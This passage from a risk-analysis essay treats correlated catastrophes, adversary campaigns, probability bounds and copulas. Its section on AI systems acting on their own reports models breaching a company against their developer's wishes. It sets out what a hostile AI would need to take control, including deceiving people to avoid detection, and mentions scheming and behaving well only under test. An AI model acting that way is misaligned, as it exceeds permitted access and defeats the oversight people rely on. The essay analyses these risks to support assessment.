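β may not cover attacks, even though an attack is also a shared cause, because it is estimated from records of accidents, which may contain no attacks. In the campaign model, an analyst who fitted β to a century without a campaign would get zero, although the true share is roughly 5%.

The model also ties the chance of common-cause failure to the component's overall reliability. If better maintenance cuts each pump's chance of failure tenfold and β stays at 10%, the chance that both fail also falls tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000. That may be reasonable for failures caused by bad lubricant or a faulty manual, but the chance that someone deliberately disables both pumps has little to do with how well they normally run and may not fall at all.

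The rules for deciding which components belong in a group also assume that failures are accidental. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), analysts look for equipment that is similar, shares an operating procedure or is in the same place. They then drop the combinations that aren't credible. For example, if a crew services three pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service, a mistake on the first will probably come to light before the crew repeats it on the third. Analysts can also drop a combination if the components would fail together only in a fire or flood and nothing in the area could start one. Both arguments are sound for accidents, but an adversary isn't repeating a mistake and may be able to cause a hazard where none would arise naturally. An adversary can also attack things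 together that share no design, procedure or location, such as hospitals and the electricity grid. The manual's list of causes includes "accidental action" by plant staff but has no separate code for sabotage.

In a 1976 passage that the National Research Council quotes, Rasmussen said that his study assumed failures were basically random, and that for deliberate human action "such an assumption is surely not valid".

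The search for shared causes is still useful, even though the number isn't. A cable route, supplier or login that two safeguards share is a weakness in both accidents and attacks, and separating the safeguards usually makes either less likely to defeat them together. But the calculation needs a separate term for attacks, based on who could reach both safeguards and would want to.

### When an estimate fails the audit

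The clearest sign that an estimate has failed is that its author can't explain where a conditional probability came from, or used a general average instead. Another sign is that the same organisation, program or adversary could affect several factors, but the calculation mentions it under only one of them or not at all. An estimate also fails if it leaves out deliberate action and presents the result as the total risk.

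Error bars that reflect only uncertainty in the inputs could easily miss the true value if the estimate wrongly assumes independence. The Commission's review noted that the uncertainties in reactor studies generally covered the input data, while the effect of different modelling assumptions could be as large or larger. According to the National Research Council, even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. Wrongly assuming independence produced an error of about a factor of 100 in both the pump example and the campaign model.

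Unwarranted precision suggests that nobody has checked an estimate this way. The Council describes a Homeland Security exercise that used made-up data for central Chicago. A regional index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, and the presenters claimed "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". If each score could be off by 20%, the true order could be the reverse. An auditor should also check that the advertised formula is the one in use. For its grants, FEMA set vulnerability to 1 everywhere, partly because it lacked the staff to assess every applicant, and gave threat a weight of only 10 or 20%. The Council concluded that the formula came close to using population as a stand-in for risk.

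A number that fails the audit is at best an estimate of how often the events would coincide by chance, and the author should present it as that until someone has examined the links between them. The number may still be right, because the factors may be close to independent or the errors may cancel.

Some analysts still think the product formula is useful enough. Ezell and colleagues defended it as a way to set priorities against terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011) reject that claim outright in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. RAND made a more modest case for dividing security money according to estimated risk, because nobody yet knew how much risk a given investment would remove, and places at higher risk probably offer more chances to reduce it. RAND also preferred estimates that avoid the worst errors across many possible futures over a single precise best guess.

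The formula is useful as a first indicator because it makes an assessor consider all three factors. A low value for one factor can be reassuring even if the factors are dependent. A successful attack needs both an attack and a gap in the defence, so it can't be more likely than either. In the example where the defence is down one day in ten, this limits the probability of a successful attack to 10%, which is the true figure, while the product gives 1%. In a first screening, an assessor can therefore safely dismiss a target if either probability is very small, provided the figure is reliable and would stay small if the attacker adapted. Several moderate numbers multiplying to a small one isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

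## Judging whether any adversary could and would combine disasters

Adding a term for campaigns to a risk estimate requires estimating c, the annual chance that an adversary attempts one, and s, the chance that a campaign causes each disaster. The historical record limits c only loosely. If something hasn't happened in n years, and the years are alike and independent, one can be 95% confident that its annual chance is below about 3/n. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to cause a pandemic, a national grid failure and a major war together since 1945. With about 80 years of no known attempts, the upper limit on c is about 4%. But in the running example, campaigns become the main cause of a triple disaster once c exceeds 8 in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that c is below that level would take about 375,000 years without an attempt, if the record were the only evidence.

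Assessors therefore have to study the possible adversaries. Intent is whether an adversary would want the disasters to happen together, and in what circumstances. Capability is whether it has the people, skill and money to cause them. Opportunity is whether it can reach the right systems at the right time. The multiplication rule joins the three:

c = P(capable) × P(intends it | capable) × P(gets an opportunity and acts this year | capable and intends it)

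Adding up the values of c for several adversaries is accurate enough as long as each value is small. All three parts have to refer to the combination, because a group that could cause any one of the disasters may not have nearly enough people to cause two in the same month.

| | States | Terrorist groups | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on intent | Military doctrine, and what the government would lose through retaliation | Declared aims, past targets, and whether supporters would accept mass deaths | Behaviour in tests and in use, especially when the system has reason to think nobody is watching |
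| Evidence on capability | Past operations and the number of expert teams | Money, trained members and failed attempts | Tests of skill, and incidents in which a system did damage |
| Evidence on opportunity | Access already gained to networks, and crises that would give a reason to use it | Access to sites and materials | Which systems the model runs or can reach |

The second factor in the formula is the probability that an adversary would combine disasters, given that it could. For human adversaries, this is probably low. A government able to cause several disasters at once has cities and trade to lose, and a pandemic would cross its own borders. Groups that would welcome a general collapse have mostly been small. If capable adversaries are less likely to be willing, multiplying the share that are capable by the share that are willing would overstate c. A misaligned AI may not fit this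 pattern because it has no population to protect, although it would still need electricity and working computers.

Evidence that s is low is usually easier to find than evidence that c is low enough. When s is 50%, as in the running example, c would have to be below 8 in a million, and few assessors could defend that claim. If s were 5%, c would only have to be below 1 in 125.

### States

The clearest public evidence that a state has prepared to disrupt several kinds of infrastructure concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials attribute to the Chinese government. In February 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The choice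 of targets didn't look like ordinary spying, and the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Officials have linked the preparations to a possible crisis over Taiwan. China denies involvement.

If the officials are right, one adversary has gained access to several sectors and would have a reason to use it everywhere at once. This is good evidence of opportunity but weaker evidence of intent, because a government can hold such access as a deterrent and never use it. It is even weaker evidence about s, because keeping a whole country's power off for weeks takes much more than access to a utility's network, the group isn't publicly known to have caused any outage, and defenders who know about an intruder can remove it.

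The Volt Typhoon case matters even for an estimate that includes a pandemic, because a state that would never release a disease can still make the product of the marginals far too low by linking war and grid failure. Suppose a major war, a long national grid failure and a pandemic each have a 1% chance each year. If half of such wars would be with a state that attacks the grid, and half of those attacks would cause a long national failure, then war and grid failure happen together in at least 0.25% of years, which is 25 times the product of their marginals. Even if pandemics are independent of both, the chance of all three in a year is at least 25 in a million, instead of one in a million.

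Access of this kind may be fairly common. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that adversaries are already operating inside industrial systems and that state-backed groups are mapping how those systems control physical equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for such systems, so he has an unusually good view of the problem and also a commercial interest in warning about it.

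States can also cause simultaneous failures without intending to. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya struck Ukraine through an accounting program that many companies there used. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. Within hours it had spread far beyond Ukraine, including to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and some American hospitals, and it damaged Russian companies too. The White House later put the total cost at more than $10 billion.

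NotPetya is strong evidence that one act can disrupt largely unrelated industries, but it is poor evidence of deliberate correlation because the attackers probably didn't intend most of the damage outside Ukraine. An assessor asked in 2016 whether Russia wanted to stop container ships and vaccine production in the same week would probably have said no. That answer may well have been correct, but it wouldn't have justified leaving the combination out of an estimate. Low intent makes a combination less likely, but a reckless adversary could still cause one. The damage was also much smaller than a catastrophe, and Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days.

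### Terrorist groups

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners in a little over an hour. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. If hijackings happened independently, at an average of one a year, four would fall on the same day about once in 1.2 billion years. A better estimate of how often hijackings happen would not have made that figure realistic, because the error comes from assuming they are independent.

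The 9/11 attacks show that a small group can coordinate several strikes, but all four used the same method, against the same airline security, after the same preparation. Causing a pandemic and a grid failure would take quite different skills. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, found that even with one method, Osama bin Laden had cancelled a second set of hijackings in Asia, evidently because they would be too hard to coordinate with those in the United States.

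The fourth aircraft is also evidence that defenders can react during a campaign. It had taken off late, and its passengers learned of the other attacks by telephone and fought the hijackers, who never reached their target. In the model, s fell sharply within about an hour. But the passengers could use the warning because it described exactly the danger they were in. A hospital would learn much less about an outbreak from news of a blackout.

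Very few terrorist groups have wanted destruction on the scale considered here. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came closer than most. It had a lot of money and trained scientists, but its several attempts to use biological weapons failed. Its best-known attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people. One group is a small sample, but its record suggests that s has been very low even for well-funded groups with extreme aims.

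If s is low, terrorist groups add little to the chance of a triple disaster, even if they try often. Suppose one of them attempted all three disasters once every ten years, with a 1% chance of causing each. The campaign term would be 0.1 × 0.01³, or 0.1 in a million, which is a tenth of the chance that the three coincide by accident. If better tools raised s to 10%, the term would rise to 100 in a million. An assessor should therefore probably worry more about AI making existing groups much more capable than about more groups forming.

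### Why large cyber campaigns have been rare

There are good reasons to doubt that even states could carry out such a campaign through computer networks. Sulmeyer (2026), in the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have almost always used them tactically, for limited and local effects. He gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, they have to work within complex rules on who may know about secret operations, and they can't assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale.

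The war in Ukraine seems to fit this account. In a report on how AI could shift the balance between attack and defence, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cites a study by Kostyuk and Gartzke of why cyberattacks played so small a part in Russia's invasion. Their limited role is stronger evidence than an absence of attacks in peacetime would be, because Russia had a strong motive, years of practice against Ukrainian networks and a war already under way.

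All three of Sulmeyer's limits matter in the campaign model. Unpredictable effects lower s and make it hard to cause two disasters in the same week. They may also deter a government that remembers NotPetya reaching Russian companies. Secrecy rules make it harder for separate teams to coordinate. The shortage of experts affects dependence most, because an adversary with only one good team has to choose between targets. In the model, an adversary that attacks one target at a time barely changes the chance of a triple disaster.

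Sulmeyer expects AI to ease all three limits, especially the shortage of experts. If he's right, AI will affect joint risk mainly by letting an adversary attack several targets at once instead of having to choose between them, rather than by making any single attack more powerful. Estimates based on how attackers behaved when experts were scarce would not reflect this change, because attackers who seemed to prefer one target at a time may only have lacked the staff to attack more.

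It is unclear how soon this will happen. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) describes the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-run cyber operations as unknown, but advises governments to expect malicious use anyway. By August 2026, more than 100 companies had warned in an open letter that organisations, including hospitals and water plants, had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The letter is a forecast, and many of its signatories sell AI or security. It predicts more attacks by more people, which would raise the marginal probabilities, but the assessor still has to judge separately whether anyone would coordinate those attacks.

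### AI systems acting on their own

If people use AI to plan or carry out attacks, the assessor should count that as a higher s for the states or groups concerned. Including it under AI as well would count the same risk twice. The estimate for AI should cover only the chance that a misaligned AI attempts a campaign for its own purposes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach. This is some evidence that AI systems can break into a real company against their developer's wishes, and that the developer may be slow to stop them. But the incident involved one company, and it isn't evidence that the models were trying to cause harm, let alone to combine several kinds of it.

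RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is the most detailed public attempt to work out what a hostile AI could do. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They deliberately considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

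The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction from pathogens or powerful greenhouse gases, though Vermeer calls every scenario "immensely challenging" and thinks none could happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would need to have that aim, control key physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

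An assessor shouldn't multiply the four probabilities as if they were independent, because a system that can deceive people well enough to stay hidden is also more likely to persuade people to give it control of physical systems.

RAND analysed the three threats one at a time, and its main findings are about each separately. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as accepting that a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together". No single method would then have to do all the damage, and a society that had already collapsed would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If one disaster reduces the harm the next has to do, finding that each is insufficient alone doesn't establish that they are insufficient together. The separate findings are therefore a poor basis for an upper limit on the combined risk.

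Critics of the study published a reply with two main objections. One was that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods human analysts had thought of. This objection applies to any list of scenarios. A list can show that a danger exists, but if none of its scenarios is convincing, that is only weak evidence of safety. The evidence is weaker still if the adversary may plan better than the people who wrote the list.

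The critics' other objection was that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and would then have unlimited time to do whatever it liked. They pointed out that the Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them. The comparison omits that a German army had already been fighting its way across the country for several days and could threaten other cities. RAND had also chosen to study extinction, and Vermeer says explicitly that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society wasn't enough to count.

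RAND found that extinction would be extremely hard to cause, but the objection is right that this is no reason to set s close to zero for a smaller campaign. A campaign that caused a pandemic, a long blackout and a war could be a terrible catastrophe even if most people survived. An AI attempting it wouldn't need to aim at extinction or survive without human maintainers. It would still need some control over physical systems and some ability to persuade people and avoid detection.

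Intent is harder to assess for an AI than for a state or a terrorist group. An AI has no history of campaigns, and what it reports about its own aims may only reflect what its training rewarded. Good behaviour in tests is some evidence of its intent, but Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI with the capacity for scheming and deception, and such a system might behave well only while being tested. The aims of different copies are also unlikely to be independent. If training gave a model a harmful aim, every copy might have it, whether it was working for a hospital or an electricity company. Giving each copy its own small, separate chance of being misaligned would repeat the mistake that the beta-factor model was designed to correct.

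### Shared weaknesses in late 2026

An adversary may be able to disrupt several kinds of infrastructure at once if they all depend on the same thing, and they increasingly depend on AI. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. A handful of private companies are receiving most of the investment in AI. AI in turn needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A grid failure could therefore disable AI that other services rely on, as well as AI that helps to run the grid.

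Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. That would remove one thing that has kept s low. A plant with fewer experienced operators would be less likely to be rescued as the reactors at Browns Ferry were.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argues that a single attack on the hardware, data centres and models behind AI could have cascading effects across several industries. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on more than how concentrated the suppliers are. For example, two utilities may buy from the same AI company but use its model only to draft letters. An assessor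 would want to know which supplier each service depends on, what the AI is allowed to control, and how long the service could run without it.

Cryptography is an even more widely shared component. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city electricity grids among the things it protects. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

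Three days earlier, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office had given a similar assurance in a joint statement. They said that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, but that AI advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. These assurances deserve considerable weight because the people giving them know what the weaknesses are. But they cover only the near future, and the government's wording does not rule out a narrow attack by a very capable adversary. Neither statement gives a probability that could be used in an estimate for 2028.

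Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Officials had named no algorithm, so outside experts were working from hints (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). One inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might affect a widely used family of encryption methods, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move to the new algorithms quickly (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

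In the meantime, an assessor can test how much the answer matters. Breaking encryption might make several targets easier to attack at the same time, although an attacker would still have to understand the equipment and get past other defences to cause a blackout. If breaking encryption raised s from 10% to 20% for all three disasters, the campaign term would rise eightfold, but if it did so for only one, the term would double. The number of adversaries able to find the same weaknesses matters too. Anthropic and OpenAI made such discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests others could follow, although the companies do not specify whether they found the same weaknesses. They have restricted access to the findings and aim to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

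Other organisations will probably take longer, so the added risk should be highest between now and the end of the migration. An estimate that averages over ten years would hide this. The migration also carries a risk even without an adversary. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take down important systems during the update. If banks, hospitals and electricity companies all replace the same component in the same few months, a fault in the replacement could make them fail together.

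## Bounding the joint risk when dependence is unknown

An assessor may study every plausible adversary and still have no value for c or s that others would accept. Even then, the marginal probabilities alone bound the probability that the disasters happen together. These bounds are wide, but if the marginals are correct, they hold for any form of dependence, including the kind a campaign creates.

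### What the marginals allow

Recall the square of area 1 containing two shapes, with areas of 0.29 and 0.22, whose overlap is the joint probability. The overlap is largest when the smaller shape lies entirely inside the larger one. It is then 0.22, more than three times the 0.0638 that independence gives. Ferson and colleagues call this perfect dependence: whenever the less likely event happens, the other happens too. The overlap is smallest when the shapes are as far apart as possible. Shapes of 0.29 and 0.22 fit side by side, so their overlap can be zero. Shapes of 0.7 and 0.6 don't fit, and must overlap by at least 0.3. In general, if the marginals are a and b:

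max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The logician George Boole already knew them in 1854, and in 1935 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved that no narrower range is possible without information about dependence. For n events they become:

max(0, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ the smallest of a₁, a₂, …, aₙ

The region where all the shapes overlap lies inside the smallest one, so the smallest shape's area is the upper limit. The lower limit comes from the areas outside the shapes, which are 1 − a₁ for the first, 1 − a₂ for the second and so on. Together they cover at most their sum, and whatever they leave uncovered lies inside every shape. With three events, this guarantees some overlap only if the marginals average more than two-thirds. For rare disasters the lower limit is therefore zero, and only the upper limit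 is informative.

In the running example, each disaster has a 1% chance a year, so the chance of all three in the same year is between 0 and 1%. Multiplying the three chances gives one in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller than the upper limit. Adding a fourth disaster with a 1% chance would lower the product to one in 100 million but leave the upper limit at 1%.

The chance of all three could reach 1% only if every year with one of the disasters had all three. Britain's grid kept running through Covid-19, so 1% would be a poor best guess. But some systems come close to perfect dependence. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of AI agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which either did, so joint failures were at least 95% as common as the agents'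 individual failure rates allowed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link, but choosing one from a different vendor made no further significant difference.

### How partial knowledge narrows the range

Sometimes an analyst knows only the direction of the dependence. If each disaster can only make the others more likely, the product of their individual probabilities becomes the lower limit. The upper limit stays at 1%, so this doesn't help someone worried about underestimating the risk. If each disaster can only make the others less likely, the product becomes the upper limit, but that assumption is hard to defend when someone might try to cause several disasters together.

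A conditional probability is usually more useful. Suppose experts agree that at most 5% of severe pandemics would come in the same year as a long grid failure. The chance of both is then at most 500 in a million. All three disasters can't be more likely than two of them, so the upper limit for all three falls from 10,000 in a million to 500. If the experts also agree that the chance of a major war is at most 20% in a year with both, the limit falls to 100 in a million.

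Knowing how often each pair of disasters coincides also narrows the range. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that if three events each have marginal probability p, and each pair has joint probability q, the probability of all three can be as low as 2q − p and as high as q. For rare events 2q − p is often negative, in which case the lower limit is zero. In the campaign model q is 350 in a million, so the chance of all three is at most 350 in a million, and the true figure is 126 in a million.

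This only works if q is correct. An analyst with a century of records from ordinary years might conclude that the disasters are pairwise independent and estimate q at 100 in a million. The upper limit would then also be 100 in a million, which is below the true figure.

Even when every pair of events is independent, as in the earlier coin example, the chance of all three happening can differ from the product of their individual chances. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives the tightest lower limit on the chance that all events happen, for any number of events that are independent in pairs. For three disasters with a 1% chance each, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 100 times the product.

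| What the analyst knows, besides the 1% marginals | Chance of all three, in a million |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 10,000 |
| Each disaster can only make the others more likely | 1 to 10,000 |
| At most 5% of pandemics coincide with a grid failure | 0 to 500 |
| Each pair coincides with probability 350 in a million | 0 to 350 |
| Each pair is independent | 0 to 100 |
| Each disaster can only make the others less likely | 0 to 1 |
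| All three are independent | 1 |

When the available information is more complicated, an analyst can find the range by computer. With three disasters, there are eight kinds of year, one for each combination of disasters that could occur. The analyst treats the probability of each kind as an unknown, requires the probabilities to add up to 1 and match whatever is known, and solves for the highest and lowest possible chance of all three disasters. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that some pattern of dependence consistent with the information reaches each end of the range, so narrowing it takes more information.

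Some kinds of extra information narrow the range much more than others. In data from a four-stage chain of AI agents, adding how often each group of three stages succeeded together made the range for all four 86% narrower. But Ferson and colleagues find that knowing the sign of the dependence between two uncertain quantities, or even their correlation coefficient, often leaves the range nearly as wide as before, because many patterns of dependence share the same correlation. People assessing catastrophic risk probably have to rely on this weaker kind of information, since they can't run thousands of trials and count how often three catastrophes coincide.

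### Interval probabilities and probability boxes

The analysis so far assumes exact marginals, but marginals are rarely known exactly. An interval probability gives a lower and an upper limit instead of one number. For example, the British register implies a probability of 1% to 6% a year for a catastrophic pandemic. The interval doesn't mean that values in the middle are more likely than values near the ends.

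A probability box, or p-box, does the same for a quantity that can take many values, such as the number of deaths. An ordinary distribution gives one probability that deaths stay below 100,000, one that they stay below a million, and so on. A p-box gives a lower and an upper limit for each of these. (Dempster–Shafer theory, a related approach, calls such limits belief and plausibility.)

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) combines p-boxes with unknown dependence in an example about how many imported animals to test for disease before admitting a herd. It uses p-boxes for the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, and ordinary distributions for the test's accuracy. If the infection rate and outbreak cost are independent of the test's accuracy, the probability of an expected loss above 3 million is between 0 and 47.5%. With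 no assumption about their dependence on the test's accuracy, the upper limit rises to 52.5%.

Dependence matters much less here than in the running example, because most of the width of the bounds comes from uncertainty about the separate inputs. An analyst should therefore find out which kind of uncertainty dominates before spending much effort on reducing either.

### Whether such wide bounds are useful

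The obvious objection is that a range from 0 to 1% gives a government almost no information. Even Bhardwaj and colleagues, who reject the independence assumption, call the corresponding assumption-free limit for their systems "right and useless". For four components that each work 75% of the time, the lower limit on the chance that all four work is zero.

Ferson and colleagues reply that the width of the range reflects real uncertainty, which is left out when the probabilities are simply multiplied. If the range is already as narrow as the evidence allows, narrowing it further requires more evidence, and they call assuming independence instead "wishful thinking". They recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and adding only what the evidence supports. This seems right as a description of what the analyst knows, but the government still has to make a decision.

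Wide bounds can settle some decisions. If the three disasters together would cost £1 trillion and their joint probability is at most 1% a year, the expected loss from the triple disaster is at most £10 billion a year. A measure that costs £15 billion a year can't pay for itself by preventing the triple disaster alone, however the three are related. A measure that costs £1 billion a year and would prevent it completely pays for itself this way only if the annual joint probability is above 1 in 1,000, which means at least 10% of pandemics would come with both a grid failure and a war. Experts can debate that percentage more usefully than whether disasters are "correlated". If they can't agree, a cautious government might choose the option with the best worst case across the range.

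Dropping assumptions one at a time also shows which of them matter. Ferson and colleagues do this for a pressure tank that can rupture while a pump fills it. It ruptures if the tank itself or a particular relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. If all these failures are independent, the chance of a rupture is about 35 in a million per use. With no assumptions about dependence, the range is 30 to 140 in a million. Nearly all of the increase in the upper bound comes from the AND-gate joining the pressure switch to the other three parts, so an engineer with time to investigate only one link should choose that one.

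### When the adversary raises the marginals

The Fréchet bounds have a deeper limitation when there is an adversary, who can cause extra disasters as well as make them coincide. As *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) sets out, the bounds apply when the marginals are known. They cover every way of rearranging the disasters among the years, but they keep the total number of each type of disaster fixed.

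For example, suppose that accidents and natural causes produce each of three disasters once in 10,000 years. An analyst who uses those figures as the marginals gets an upper limit of 100 in a million on the yearly chance of all three. Now add the adversary from the campaign model, which attempts a campaign once in 1,000 years on average and has a 50% chance of causing each disaster. The chance of all three is then about 125 in a million, which is above the limit. The Fréchet formula is still correct, but the analyst's marginals leave out the adversary. With the adversary included, each marginal is about 600 in a million, six times the figure the analyst used.

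In the running example, the same adversary raises each disaster's marginal probability only from 1% to 1.049%, and the joint probability stays far below 1%. The rarer the disasters are without an adversary, the more easily an adversary can push the risk above a limit based on past records.

One correction is to express each disaster's marginal probability as a range whose upper end includes attacks. The joint probability can then be no higher than the smallest upper end. Ferson and colleagues give an example with one probability between 0.15% and 0.25% and another between 0.025% and 0.035%. If nothing is known about dependence, the joint probability is between 0 and 0.035%. To set each upper end, an assessor can start with the highest plausible chance of the disaster without a campaign, then add the highest plausible chance of a campaign (c) times the highest plausible chance that it causes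 that disaster (s). For the three very rare disasters, this gives 100 + 1,000 × 0.5, or 600 in a million, which is safely above the true joint probability of 125 in a million. The upper ends must also allow for attackers who switch targets when defences improve.

The chance of all three disasters can be no higher than the smallest of their individual upper bounds, so an assessor should concentrate on whichever disaster seems hardest to cause. If there were good evidence that the chance of a long national grid failure, from accidents and attacks together, is at most 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of all three disasters could be no higher, even if the estimates for pandemics and wars were poor.

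An assessor can often get a narrower range by applying the bounds only where dependence is unknown. Ferson and colleagues point out that one calculation can assume independence between some events and nothing about others. Suppose the assessor is willing to defend independence in ordinary years but not within a campaign, where the dependence is unknown. In the campaign model, ordinary years contribute about 1 in a million. Within a campaign, the chance that all three attempts succeed is between 0 and 50%, so campaigns contribute between 0 and 500 in a million. The total is therefore between about 1 and 501 in a million. The upper limit is about twenty times lower than the limit from the marginals alone.

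This limit depends on the highest value of c the assessor considers plausible. If campaigns might come once a century instead of once in 1,000 years, the limit rises to about 5,000 in a million. For a given c and s, narrowing the range further requires a claim about how success in one part of a campaign affects the chance of success in the others.

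## Modelling dependence with copulas

The marginal distributions alone are consistent with a wide range of joint probabilities, so analysts who need a single figure also have to describe the dependence. Many, especially in banks and insurance companies, use a copula, a function that combines marginal distributions into a joint distribution and fully describes their dependence.

Copulas are designed for quantities that vary in size, such as deaths from epidemics or hours of lost electricity. The analyst turns each quantity into a percentile, so a year at the 99th percentile for deaths is worse than 99 years in 100. The copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles. It describes whether bad years for one quantity tend to be bad years for the other, but not how many people die or how long the power is out.

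This separation is always possible, by a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959. For two quantities, Haugh (2016), in *An Introduction to Copulas*, gives it in this form:

F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

F(x₁, x₂) is the probability that the first quantity is at most x₁ and the second at most x₂. F₁ and F₂ are the marginal distributions, and C is the copula. The theorem also works in reverse, so any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. Epidemiologists can therefore estimate one marginal and power engineers another, and someone else can model the dependence afterwards.

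The copula is unique only if the marginals are continuous. If the records show only whether each disaster happened, many copulas fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to assume one.

### From marginals to simulated years

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. To simulate a year with a pandemic severity and a grid severity, an analyst would:

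1. Choose a correlation ρ, say 0.5.
2. Draw two independent random numbers, Z₁ and Z₂, from the standard normal distribution.
3. Set X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × Z₂. These two scores have correlation ρ.
4. Convert each score to its percentile on the bell curve.
5. Look up the death toll at the first percentile and the length of the blackout at the second, using the two marginal distributions.
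6. Repeat this a million times and count the years in which both are catastrophic.

For example, if Z₁ is 2.5 and Z₂ is 1.4, the scores are 2.5 and 2.46. Both are just above the 99th percentile, so if each disaster has a marginal probability of 1%, the year counts as having both.

The Student t copula needs one more step. After step 3, the analyst draws a random number from a chi-squared distribution, divides it by that distribution's degrees of freedom, and divides both scores by the square root of the result. Step 4 then uses the t distribution instead of the bell curve. When the number they are divided by is small, both scores become large together, which happens more often with fewer degrees of freedom.

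The choice of copula matters a lot even when the marginals and the correlation are the same. For two events with a 1% chance each, the formulas give:

| Copula | Chance of both | Chance of one, given the other | Tail dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 13 in 10,000 | 13% | 0 |
| Student t, correlation 0.5, 4 degrees of freedom | 29 in 10,000 | 29% | 0.25 |
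| Student t, correlation 0.5, 3 degrees of freedom | 33 in 10,000 | 33% | 0.31 |
| Perfect dependence | 100 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

The independence copula multiplies the percentiles. The perfect-dependence copula takes the smaller of them, which puts the joint probability at the upper Fréchet bound.

The gap between the joint probabilities given by the Gaussian and t copulas widens as more events have to coincide. In *Quantitative Risk Management*, Embrechts, Frey and colleagues (2020) take five investments, each pair with a correlation of 0.5, and calculate how often all five have one of their worst 1% of days at the same time. This happens about once in 51 years under the Gaussian copula and about once in five years under the t copula with 3 degrees of freedom. An analyst who knew every marginal and every correlation exactly could therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten by choosing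 the wrong copula.

### Why the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence

Tail dependence is the tendency of two quantities to take extreme values together. It is measured by the coefficient in the last column of the table, which is the probability that one quantity is above its q-th percentile given that the other is above its own, in the limit as q approaches 100.

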